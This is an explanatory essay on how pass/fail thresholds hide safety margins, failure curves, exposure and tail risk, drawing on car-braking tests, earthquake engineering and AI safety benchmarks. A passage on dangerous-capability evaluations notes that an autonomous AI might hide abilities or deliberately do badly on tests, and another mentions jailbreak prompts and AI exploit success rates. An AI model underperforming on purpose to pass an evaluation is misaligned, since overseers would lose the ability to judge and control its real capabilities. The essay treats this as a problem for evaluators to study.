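# What pass/fail evaluation thresholds reveal about AI system failure in severe, rare conditions

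## What a pass/fail test measures and what it leaves out

A pass/fail evaluation compares a system's result on a set of trials with a fixed pass mark. Regulators use such evaluations to decide which cars may go on sale, and AI developers use them to decide whether a model is ready for release or needs stronger safeguards first. The trials cover a limited range of conditions, but people then use the system in a wider range, including conditions much harsher than any the testers tried and others too rare for them to have met. The verdict omits facts needed to judge how much a pass means in this wider range.

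### A braking test

Automatic emergency braking is a convenient first case because its failures are easy to see. A camera, usually paired with radar, scans the road ahead. When the software predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted, it applies the brakes. For *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), engineers at the American Automobile Association drove three 2024-model cars at a stationary dummy car on a closed track and left the braking to the system. Each car made 15 runs, five each at 12, 25 and 35 mph. If a pass means stopping without contact, the cars passed all 45 runs.

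The engineers then raised the speed to 45 mph, and to 55 mph for any car that still stopped every time. The distances below are averages over five runs, measured from the front bumper to the dummy.

| 2024 model | 35 mph | 45 mph | 55 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru Outback | 5 of 5 stops, 7.0 ft to spare | 5 of 5 stops, 5.7 ft to spare | 0 of 5 stops, impacts at 8 to 29 mph |
| Jeep Grand Cherokee | 5 of 5 stops, 7.0 ft to spare | 0 of 5 stops, impacts below 5 mph | no runs |
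| Nissan Rogue | 5 of 5 stops, 5.3 ft to spare | 5 of 5 stops, 1.5 ft to spare | no warning and no braking in 2 attempts |

A buyer who saw only the verdicts up to 35 mph would have thought the three cars equal. Those verdicts leave out the safety margin, the distance between a measured value and the value at which harm or failure is expected. At 45 mph neither the Nissan nor the Subaru hit the dummy, but two of the Nissan's five stops ended about two inches from it. Margins carry more information than verdicts, but they can also mislead. The Jeep and the Subaru had the same average margin at 35 mph, yet at 45 mph the Jeep hit the dummy every time while the Subaru never did.

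The verdicts also omit how performance changes as severity rises. Severity is how harsh a condition is on a stated scale, in this case speed. The failure curve plots the probability of failure against severity, and a test at one speed supplies a single point on it. The Jeep's failure at 45 mph was graceful, meaning that performance declined gradually, as the brakes still took off more than 40 mph before contact. A failure also counts as graceful if the system ends in a safe state, such as a car that pulls over. The Nissan failed abruptly, meaning that failures rose sharply after a small increase in severity. It stopped five times out of five at 45 mph but did nothing at 55 mph, so the driver had to swerve. Its shrinking stopping distances suggested that it would soon brake a little too late, but AAA attributed the failure at 55 mph to the system not detecting the dummy. With one car and two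 attempts, the result illustrates abrupt failure but is a weak basis for judging the model as a whole.

A pass/fail test also leaves out how harmful a failure is. The Jeep's worst impact came at just under 5 mph and the Subaru's at almost 29 mph. For cars of the same weight, the faster impact carries more than thirty times the energy, but each counts as one failure. People who worry about tail risk, the probability and size of the rarest and worst outcomes, need to know which of the two they are dealing with.

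Severity matters only together with exposure, which is how often conditions of each severity occur in actual use. A weakness at 55 mph matters little in a car that never leaves town. Test conditions can differ greatly from exposure, as AAA's *Braking Bad* (2022) shows. The mandated test speeds at that time were 12 and 25 mph. AAA tested rear-end crashes at 30 and 40 mph and added two kinds of intersection crash: the T-bone, in which one car drives into the side of another, and the left turn in front of an oncoming car. From 2016 to 2020, those two kinds accounted for 39.2% of deaths in crashes between two passenger vehicles, excluding crashes in which the striking vehicle first skidded or left the road. According to AAA's *Study*, a press release on the same tests, the systems prevented 17 of 20 rear-end crashes at 30 mph and 6 of 20 at 40 mph. They prevented none of the intersection crashes,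 and neither warned the driver nor slowed the car. The 2024 cars did far better in rear-end tests, but AAA tested them only with a stationary target straight ahead, so their clean record doesn't show how they would perform at intersections.

### Design conditions

No system withstands everything, so engineers choose a design condition, the worst case they build the system to withstand. For a seawall, it might be a flood of a certain height. The United States rule on emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, sets design conditions for cars. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid all contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. AAA notes that the rule requires a fully automatic stop only up to 50 mph, and that above that speed the system supplements the driver's own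 braking. The design condition for a driver who does nothing is therefore 50 mph, and AAA's test runs at 55 mph exceeded it.

Testers usually stop at the design condition because the manufacturer has made no commitment beyond it, and because harsher trials cost more and endanger people. AAA, for example, let its drivers abort any run that looked likely to end in a high-speed crash. A pass therefore covers conditions up to that limit but doesn't show whether performance would decline gradually or collapse just past it. Nuclear regulators have built a body of rules around this limit, and the 2011 Fukushima accident went beyond it. The plant withstood the earthquake, but the tsunami then overflowed the seawall.

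No instrument measures how harsh a request to a language model is, as a speedometer measures a car's speed. The closest thing a model has to a design condition is the set of prompts or tasks that the testers wrote, and deciding whether a new request is harsher than those often takes judgment.

### Tests in which a low score is the pass

The braking trials are a performance test, which a system passes by doing something well enough to score above a threshold. In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators try to get an AI model to do something harmful, such as breaking into software, and the model passes if its score stays below the threshold.

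Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests for dangerous abilities can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. A model that completes a harmful task certainly has the ability. A pass does not show that the ability is absent, because the evaluators may have failed to draw it out. Their best example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes finding and exploiting a common kind of programming error, the buffer overflow. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions that surround a model while it works, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. If passing meant exploiting fewer than 20% of the flaws, the model would have passed on the first measurement and failed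 on the second, though the model itself had not changed.

In these tests, the user's skill and effort play the part that speed plays for a car. Barnett and Thiergart allow that a low score could still be good evidence about human misuse if the evaluators are better than any likely attacker at getting results out of the model. Access to versions without safety training, or permission to train the model further on the dangerous task, might give evaluators that advantage, as long as nobody steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart see no such remedy for a system that acts on its own, because it might use abilities its evaluators never found or deliberately do badly on the test.

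### How benchmark designers score safety

Most published tests of AI safety are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. The team searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences, along with preprints, for papers whose title or abstract combined the word "benchmark" with a term such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming", then checked the abstracts by hand. Two of the researchers coded ten benchmarks separately and compared their labels, and the team revised its coding rules where they disagreed. All five researchers then divided up the coding, and a colleague cross-checked each assignment. After 160 benchmarks, the team found no new patterns in method in further batches of 10 to 15, and it continued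 to 210 to confirm this. The sample is good for finding out what practices exist, but it was not drawn at random, so the percentages describe these 210 benchmarks and may be somewhat off for the field at large.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) used the proportion of binary outcomes as their main or only measure, such as harmful or harmless, biased or unbiased, and attack succeeded or failed. These benchmarks need not have a pass mark for the overall score, but they lose information by giving each item a pass/fail verdict. An answer that narrowly avoids being harmful counts the same as a flat refusal. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of harm, and 14 of those justified their levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The other 22 relied on the designers' judgment or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

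Yu and colleagues found that 170 of 210 benchmarks (81%) tested only predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). Another 33 looked for new variants of risks that researchers already anticipated, and only two looked for unforeseen failures. Although people often use these models in long conversations, 143 of the benchmarks consisted of single exchanges, with one prompt and one reply.

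How often users make a type of request can greatly change what a model's score on it means in practice. Yu and colleagues took results for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, on a benchmark called AIR 2024, in which passing an item means refusing a harmful request. The model refused 98% of requests about self-harm, 85% of those about violence and extremism, and 81% of those for sexual content. They multiplied the share it did not refuse by how often each topic comes up in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They estimated that the model would let through a request for sexual content about once in 90 queries, one about violence once in 830, and one about self-harm once in 90,000. The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only four percentage points, but the estimated frequencies differ almost tenfold. These figures are rough because WildChat's users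 are not typical of everyone, as Yu and colleagues concede, and because the estimates are accurate only if the model refuses real requests as readily as the benchmark's versions.

They propose going one step further and writing expected harm as a product:

expected harm = benchmark failure rate × prevalence × severity of each harm

Existing benchmarks supply the failure rate, but prevalence, which is a form of exposure here, and severity must come from elsewhere. The product of all three is still an average. A trivial harm that happens daily and a disaster that happens once in a century can give the same figure, so the product cannot replace an account of tail risk.

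The finding on severity has some independent support. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), also reports that severity-weighted scoring is rare. Of the 40 behavioural benchmarks it covers, 34 put the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where its actions have no outside effects. That is sensible, but it means evaluators can only guess at the size of real damage. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs alone from tests of how those outputs affect people's behaviour, decisions and connected systems, and harm shows up in the second kind.

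### The case for pass marks

Pass marks remain in use for good practical reasons. They require fewer trials. AAA needed fifteen runs per car for its standard trials, and tracing how each car's failures rise with speed would have taken many more, some of them dangerous. Pass marks also make results comparable, since every system faces the same trials and the same threshold. The simplest thresholds are also easy to measure and can be verified by outsiders, which is why some of the experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) favoured limits on the computing power used to train a model. Thresholds based on what a model can do are harder to set because the evaluations behind them are still weak.

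A published threshold is also hard to renegotiate, although the deadline for meeting it is evidently still open to bargaining. In June 2024, carmakers petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to reconsider the braking rule. By National Law Review's account, the agency granted parts of the petitions that November but left the rule largely unchanged. The industry's trade association went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, after preliminary tests of 2025 models showed systems struggling at high speeds and in low light.

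The episode also shows that a pass/fail threshold can force a regulator to make a decision. In its notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worried that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, and that the law would then prohibit their sale. A finding that cars stop somewhat less reliably at higher speeds would not have required anyone to act. But because many cars might fail to meet the threshold, the regulator had to enforce, change or postpone it.

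AI developers and their critics want something similar from capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart have doubts about low scores, but they value test results as shared reference points that help governments and companies coordinate. METR, a nonprofit that designs dangerous-capability tests, helps companies write policies based on such thresholds. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, its policy director, Chris Painter, describes these policies as rules for when a company must increase its security as its models improve. The template in METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* includes hazardous-capability thresholds, an early warning protocol, and a section on halting development and deployment. What these thresholds would require of companies in practice is less settled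 than it is for cars. Most participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* agreed that a company should disclose a breach publicly and inform the main parties affected, but they did not agree on what else it should have to do.

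## From one pass mark to a full failure curve

The formula that Yu and colleagues propose gives a system one failure rate for each kind of harm. Most systems fail more often as conditions get harsher, so a fuller version adds up the harm at every severity:

expected harm per use = Σ e(s) × p(s) × L(s), summed over all severities s

Here e(s) is the exposure, the share of uses at severity s. The failure curve gives p(s), the probability of failure at that severity, and L(s) is the average loss when the system fails there, in money, injuries or some other unit. If severity varies continuously, as speed does, an integral replaces the sum. A test at one severity gives a value of p(s) for one term, and a pass puts an upper limit on that value, but every other term is still unknown.

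### The lognormal failure curve

Earthquake engineers call failure curves fragility functions, and use them to estimate how likely a building is to collapse as the shaking gets stronger. The most widely used form, according to OpenQuake's *Lognormal Fragility Functions*, a documentation page for earthquake-risk software, is the lognormal curve:

P(fail at s) = Φ(ln(s/m)/β)

The median capacity, m, is the severity at which the system fails half the time, and β is the spread. The formula takes the natural logarithm of the severity divided by m, then divides the result by β. This gives the number of standard deviations by which the severity is above or below the median capacity. Φ converts that number into the probability of failure, which is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it. At s = m, the logarithm is zero, so the probability is 50%.

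The spread exists because equally severe conditions can differ in other ways. Two earthquakes with the same measured intensity can shake a building differently, and only one of them may bring it down. If engineers scale each earthquake up until the building just collapses, they get a different breaking point for each. The formula assumes that the logarithms of these breaking points follow a bell curve. Baker (2015), in *Efficient analytical fragility function fitting using dynamic structural analysis*, notes that researchers have found this assumption reasonable in a number of cases, though his methods also work with other curves. He gives 0.4 as a common value of β for collapse. Failure goes from abrupt to graceful as β increases.

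Suppose passing means failing at most 1% of the time at severity 1, and two systems each fail exactly 1% of the time. Since Φ(−2.326) = 0.01, each system satisfies ln(1/m)/β = −2.326, so m = e^(2.326β). This equation can't determine both m and β, because every β has an m that gives the same test result. A system with a steep curve, β = 0.2, has m ≈ 1.59, and one with a gradual curve, β = 0.8, has m ≈ 6.43.

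| Severity | Steep system (β = 0.2) fails | Gradual system (β = 0.8) fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3.5 times in a billion | 0.07% of the time |
| 1 (tested) | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 3% |
| 2 | 87% | 7% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 17% |

At twice the tested severity, the steep system almost always fails, while the gradual one usually does not. At half the tested severity, the gradual system fails about 200,000 times as often as the steep one, although it still rarely fails.

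Building codes have the same problem. *Thoughts on Building Seismic Performance Objectives*, in Structure magazine, explains that the US standard ASCE 7-10 accepts up to a 10% probability of partial or total collapse in the "maximum considered" earthquake. In an earthquake 50% more intense, a building exactly at that limit would collapse about 39% of the time if β = 0.4 and about 77% of the time if β = 0.2.

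### How exposure decides which system is safer

Suppose people use both systems at severity 0.5, except for occasional uses at severity 2. If one use in 10,000 is at severity 2, the steep system fails about 87 times per million uses and the gradual system about 712 times. If one use in 100 is at severity 2, the steep system fails about 8,700 times per million uses and the gradual system about 1,400 times. The two systems fail equally often when about one use in 1,140 is at severity 2. Even a buyer who knew both failure curves perfectly would need to know how often each severity occurs in use to choose between them.

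Earthquakes come in all intensities, and Baker describes their exposure with a power law: the yearly number of earthquakes stronger than s is k₀ × s^(−k), where k₀ sets the overall frequency. He uses k = 2 and k = 3 as typical of seismically active parts of the United States, so that each doubling of intensity makes earthquakes four or eight times rarer. Combined with a lognormal failure curve, this exposure gives an exact answer:

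failures per year = k₀ × m^(−k) × e^(k²β²/2)

Under these conditions, the steep system would fail nearly five times as often as the gradual one if k = 2, and more than four times as often if k = 3. The gradual system is the worse choice only when k exceeds about 4.65, meaning each doubling of severity makes conditions at least 25 times rarer.

Baker's results suggest that testers should concentrate on more moderate conditions than the most extreme ones. Very strong earthquakes are so rare that, for a typical building in Los Angeles, the intensities that contribute most to the risk of collapse lie below the median capacity. Baker simulated a tester who runs 40 trials at each of three intensities, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each choice of intensities to find which one estimated the yearly collapse rate most precisely. With the best choice, the building collapsed about 2% of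 the time at the lowest intensity and 40% to 50% of the time at the highest.

A tester therefore has to observe some failures. Baker points out that if someone tests at only two intensities and sees no collapses at one of them, no unique curve fits the results. The Subaru in AAA's braking trials is an example. It always stopped at 45 mph and never at 55 mph, which fits any sufficiently steep curve with a median between those speeds. Even a good design leaves a fair amount of uncertainty. With 45 simulated trials at each of three intensities, the standard error was about 6% for m, 20% for β, and between 15% and 33% for the collapse rate. Those figures assume the true curve is lognormal, which a real tester wouldn't know.

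### Exposure by topic

Chatbot requests have no agreed severity scale, but the same sum can be taken over topics instead. The estimates for Claude 3 Haiku in the previous section came from an appendix where Yu and colleagues did this calculation for 20 models, counting a refusal of a harmful request as a pass. Most of the nearly tenfold gap between the estimates for sexual content and violence came from prevalence, since 5.93% of WildChat's requests concern sexual content and 0.79% concern violence or extremism.

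Yu and colleagues cite this calculation as evidence that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in deployment risk. But the gap in their figures is between two topics within one model. They apply the same prevalence to every model, so two models with the same refusal rate on a topic get the same estimate for it.

In their data, Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, refused 84.4% of requests across the whole benchmark, while the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3 refused 70.9%. But adding up the estimates for the four topics in the appendix (self-harm, hate, sexual content, and violence) gives one harmful answer in 50 queries for Opus and one in 73 for Llama. Opus does worse on these topics because it refused only 68.8% of requests for sexual content, by far the most common of the four, while Llama refused 80.2%. The benchmark covers many other topics, and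 including them might undo this reversal. The sum also treats an explicit story and advice on self-harm as equally bad.

### When similar errors cause different losses

Accounting for the loss from each failure can change the ranking again. In the earlier example with one use in 10,000 at severity 2, the steep system failed far less often than the gradual one. But if a failure causes 1 unit of harm at severity 0.5 and 100 units at severity 2, the steep system's expected harm is about 8,700 units per million uses, compared with about 1,400 for the gradual system, because almost all of the steep system's failures occur at severity 2.

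Estimating loss is harder for language than for collisions, because a trivial error and a deadly one can look almost the same in text. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for air traffic control around this difficulty. It tests performance without setting a pass mark. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*, the team was led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and presented the benchmark in October 2026 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

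In one task, a model reads 500 transcribed radio messages and must pick out the actions and details in each. Five controllers supplied the correct answers. Ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India determined the weight of each kind of detail. Callsigns (which identify aircraft), runways and altitudes have a weight of 1.0, headings 0.8, radio frequencies 0.4, and the name of the control unit 0.2. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026), an earlier and smaller study by the same group, explains such differences: a wrong callsign can direct a clearance to the wrong aircraft, and a wrong runway can lead a pilot to enter a runway without permission.

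Chang and colleagues then compare two ways of combining the weights. The linear score is the share of the total weight that the model recovered, so several minor details can make up for a missed altitude. The geometric score is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the details together, so each missed detail contributes a factor close to zero and pulls down the entire score. When a model turned "descend flight level 240" into "descend flight level 250", an error of a thousand feet, its linear score was 0.68 and its geometric score was 0.02. For a wrong control unit, the scores were 0.92 and 0.39.

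Controllers' judgments give the geometric score some support. Across 200 model outputs, its correlation with how acceptable controllers found them was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for the linear score and 0.44 for a standard accuracy measure that treats all details alike. But the score is not a scale of harm, because its value depends on the constant used to represent a miss. The formula uses 0.00001 because zero has no logarithm. In a worked example with a missed heading, this gives a score of 0.02, while a constant of 0.001 would give 0.10. Chang and colleagues report that varying the constant did not change the models' overall scores or rankings, but the claim about scores seems inconsistent with the formula.

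The paper's main finding is that standard accuracy overstates reliability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, scored 0.737 on the standard measure and 0.541 on the geometric one. Part of this gap comes from how the scores are calculated, because a geometric mean cannot exceed the linear mean of the same results. The paper's other task offers better evidence for the finding.

Pilots repeat instructions back to the controller, who listens for mistakes. The models judged whether each of 1,000 readbacks was correct and rated the danger of any error, on a four-level scale from correct to extreme. GPT-4o mini was right about correctness 79.4% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus 77.8%. Their geometric scores on the radio messages were also nearly equal, at 0.338 and 0.343. But GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 45.9% of all cases, compared with 4.9% for Qwen-Plus. Because 300 of the readbacks were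 correct and could not be underrated, GPT-4o mini underrated about two-thirds of the faulty ones.

The researchers largely fixed this by adding rules and examples to the prompt. GPT-4o mini's rate of underrating fell to 4.9%, while its accuracy on the yes-or-no question rose only from 79.4% to 80.2%. A tester who applied a pass mark only to yes-or-no accuracy would have missed both the underrating and the improvement.

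A limit on underrating alone wouldn't be enough, because a model could meet it by rating every case extreme. Llama 3.1 8B underrated only 3.1% of cases but chose the right level in 24.4%, which suggests that it exaggerated the danger in most of the others. The benchmark also provides little information about exposure, because it contains 100 examples of each of ten types of readback, including three harmless types. Chang and colleagues warn against using it to estimate how often errors occur in live traffic.

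### From average loss to tail risk

Yu and colleagues roughly estimate what copyright claims could cost an AI platform. In one test, jailbreaks got GPT-4 Turbo to reproduce protected material 0.6% of the time. About 1% of WildChat's queries contain a well-known jailbreak, and about two copyright lawsuits are filed in the United States for every thousand takedown notices. A platform with 1,000 daily users, each making ten queries a day, handles 3.65 million queries a year. A typical court award is $31,591. Rounding each of these figures to a whole or half power of ten and multiplying them gives an expected liability of about $10,000 a year.

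The calculation raises its estimate by assuming that every infringing answer draws a takedown notice and every lawsuit ends in an award, but lowers it by using a typical award. Yu and colleagues found that typical award by averaging the logarithms of 202 awards, which gives very large awards little influence. The range within two standard deviations of that average runs from $345 to $2.9 million. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, their ordinary average is about $400,000, roughly thirteen times the typical award. Expected harm depends on the ordinary average, so the estimate should rise by the same factor. Yu and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration and say they meant to describe typical conditions, not the worst case.

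An accurate average can obscure rare, catastrophic losses, so financial risk managers also look at the worst outcomes separately. One common measure is value at risk, a quantile of the losses. If the 99% daily value at risk is 10 units, losses are at most 10 units on 99% of days. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the remaining 1% of days.

Suppose that systems A and B both lose between 0 and 10 units on 99% of days. On the remaining 1%, A always loses 12, while B loses 12 on 90% of those days and 1,000 on the other 10%. Both have a 99% value at risk of 10 and would pass a test that allowed losses above 10 on at most 1% of days. A's expected shortfall is 12, while B's is about 111 (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 1,000).

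A pass mark for the frequency of breaches works like a limit on value at risk, since each breach counts once, however large it is. A limit on expected shortfall would separate A from B, but checking it takes more data. B loses 1,000 units on only one day in 1,000, so a tester who watched it for 100 days would have about a 90% chance of never seeing such a loss and would probably conclude that the systems were equally safe.

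### What the curve assumes

A failure curve puts all conditions on a single scale of severity, which is a simplification even for earthquakes. Baker doubts that engineers can represent extreme shaking by scaling up the recording of a moderate earthquake, and he favours methods that allow different recordings at each intensity. For a language model, longer tasks, noisier documents and more cunning attackers are different kinds of difficulty, and a model may withstand one far better than another. A new cause of failure may also appear partway along the scale, as it did when AAA's Nissan failed to detect the dummy at 55 mph. Researchers would have to measure the curves to find out whether real models follow anything like the smooth lognormal shape.

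The formula for expected harm also requires knowing the exposure, meaning how often each condition occurs. For Los Angeles, Baker could use a curve from the US Geological Survey. Chatbot developers can count past requests, but people change what they ask as models improve. Attackers are a worse difficulty because they look for the conditions in which a system fails and then return to them. The exposure they create depends on the failure curve itself, whereas the frequency of earthquakes doesn't depend on how weak the buildings are.

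The usual way to fit a curve assumes that trials fail independently. Baker notes that engineers break this assumption when they reuse the same earthquake recordings at several intensities, although anecdotal evidence suggests that the estimates change little. Dependence matters more once a system is in use. It doesn't change the expected harm, provided each failure does no more harm when others happen alongside it, but it can greatly change the risk of extreme harm. If 1,000 copies of a system each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, ten will fail on an average day. If the failures are independent, more than 20 copies will fail on fewer than one day in 500. If a shared flaw makes all the copies fail together, as could happen in a fleet of identical driverless cars, all 1,000 will fail on one day in 100.

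## What a record of passed tests can prove about rare failures

Baker's method of fitting a failure curve works only if testers see some failures. Many systems whose failures could kill people finish testing without any, and their developers offer the clean record as evidence of safety. Even under ideal conditions, such a record rules out only failure rates high enough that the tests would probably have produced a failure.

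### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system has the same unknown probability p of failing each test, and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for another. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

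(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3%. If people use the system a billion times, a failure rate just under the bound would mean almost three million failures. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure per billion uses, testers would need about three billion clean tests.

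This bound has 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because the calculation doesn't account for how common systems with higher rates were before testing.

An upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate is far too high when the errors are fatal. Testers who also record near misses can try to extrapolate from them, but a list of passes alone provides no further data to analyse.

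### What a pass mark lets through

Many performance tests allow a few failures. Suppose a system passes if it fails at most one of 100 independent tests. A system with a true failure rate of 3% has no failures with probability 0.97^100, or 4.76%, and exactly one with probability 100 × 0.03 × 0.97^99, or 14.71%. It therefore passes about 19% of the time, although its failure rate is three times the 1% that the pass mark seems to allow.

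| True failure rate | Chance of at most 1 failure in 100 | Chance of at most 10 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 74% | 58% |
| 2% | 40% | 1% |
| 3% | 19% | below 0.01% |

Both columns use a pass mark of 1%, but the longer test is much better at catching bad systems. After a pass with one failure in 100, testers can rule out only failure rates above about 4.7% at 95% confidence.

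In a dangerous-capability test, a model passes by completing few harmful tasks, so the calculation counts its successes as failures. If the pass mark allows at most one success in 100 tasks, a model that would complete 3% of such tasks still passes about 19% of the time. Evaluators can also fail to draw out an ability the model has, a separate error that Barnett and Thiergart describe.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

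*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the zero-failure bound to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives roughly 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. At the time, Google's cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, has since built up a crash record large enough to allow comparisons with human drivers.

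The 275 million miles are a minimum, because testers would have to drive further if even one death occurred. If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, it would take 8.8 billion miles, and about 96 deaths, to estimate their death rate to within 20%. Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is no higher.

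Aviation has stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers software that is allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour missions. Software that just meets this target would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

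Butler and Finelli examined two shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, but the later bugs would appear so rarely that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

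The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. The system then fails only when at least two versions are wrong about the same input. If each version errs once in a million runs and their errors are independent, two or more err together about three times in a trillion runs. But an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, found far more shared errors than would be expected if the errors were independent. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so a version is more likely to fail where another has failed. Language models may also share errors when developers use one to check another trained on similar data.

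Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more and about a 0.1% chance of lasting a million more. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but needs even odds of a million more must already believe, before testing, that the program is reliable enough to run that long.

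Such targets can make sense even if nobody can test for them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a rate of one failure per billion hours still means about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and stood by its message, but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into it. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, the main doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results catches every failure.

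### Adding evidence from before the test

If testing alone can't support a strong claim, an assessor can combine the test results with other evidence. Bayesian methods do this by starting from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few assessors could justify a complete prior, and when the record contains no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers have developed since 2011, requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

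Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's problem. Their assessor has a confidence θ, before any road tests, that the car meets an engineering goal ε, which is a death rate one hundredth of the human one. The assessor wants to show that the rate is below the human rate, b. In the most pessimistic case, a good car only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just worse than a human driver. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence is

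θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets its safety goal needs 69 million clean miles to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. One who starts at 10% needs 476 million. By the same formula, starting at about 50% gives roughly RAND's 275 million. The first assessor needs fewer miles but was already at least 90% confident of the conclusion, so the 69 million miles added at most five percentage points.

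The assessor therefore needs evidence for the prior from a source other than the same test miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without relying on machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor would then look at how many similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. Simulated driving could provide further evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends using structured interviews to turn experts' judgment of such evidence into probabilities, then checking whether other defensible values would change the conclusion.

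A good track record supports less confidence than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded on all of its first n projects, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance that the next project falls short is one in twelve. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry still wasn't collecting data on how well its methods worked.

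The problem is worse for general-purpose AI. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that research on keeping AI systems in line with human values lacks base rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions, so a specific numerical target makes little sense there. Without base rates, an assessor who claims 90% prior confidence in a language model has little evidence for that figure.

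Software updates weaken the evidence further. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Zhao and colleagues let some evidence from the old version count toward the new one. If a car's old version has driven 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no less safe, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor has no direct evidence that the new version meets the engineering goal.

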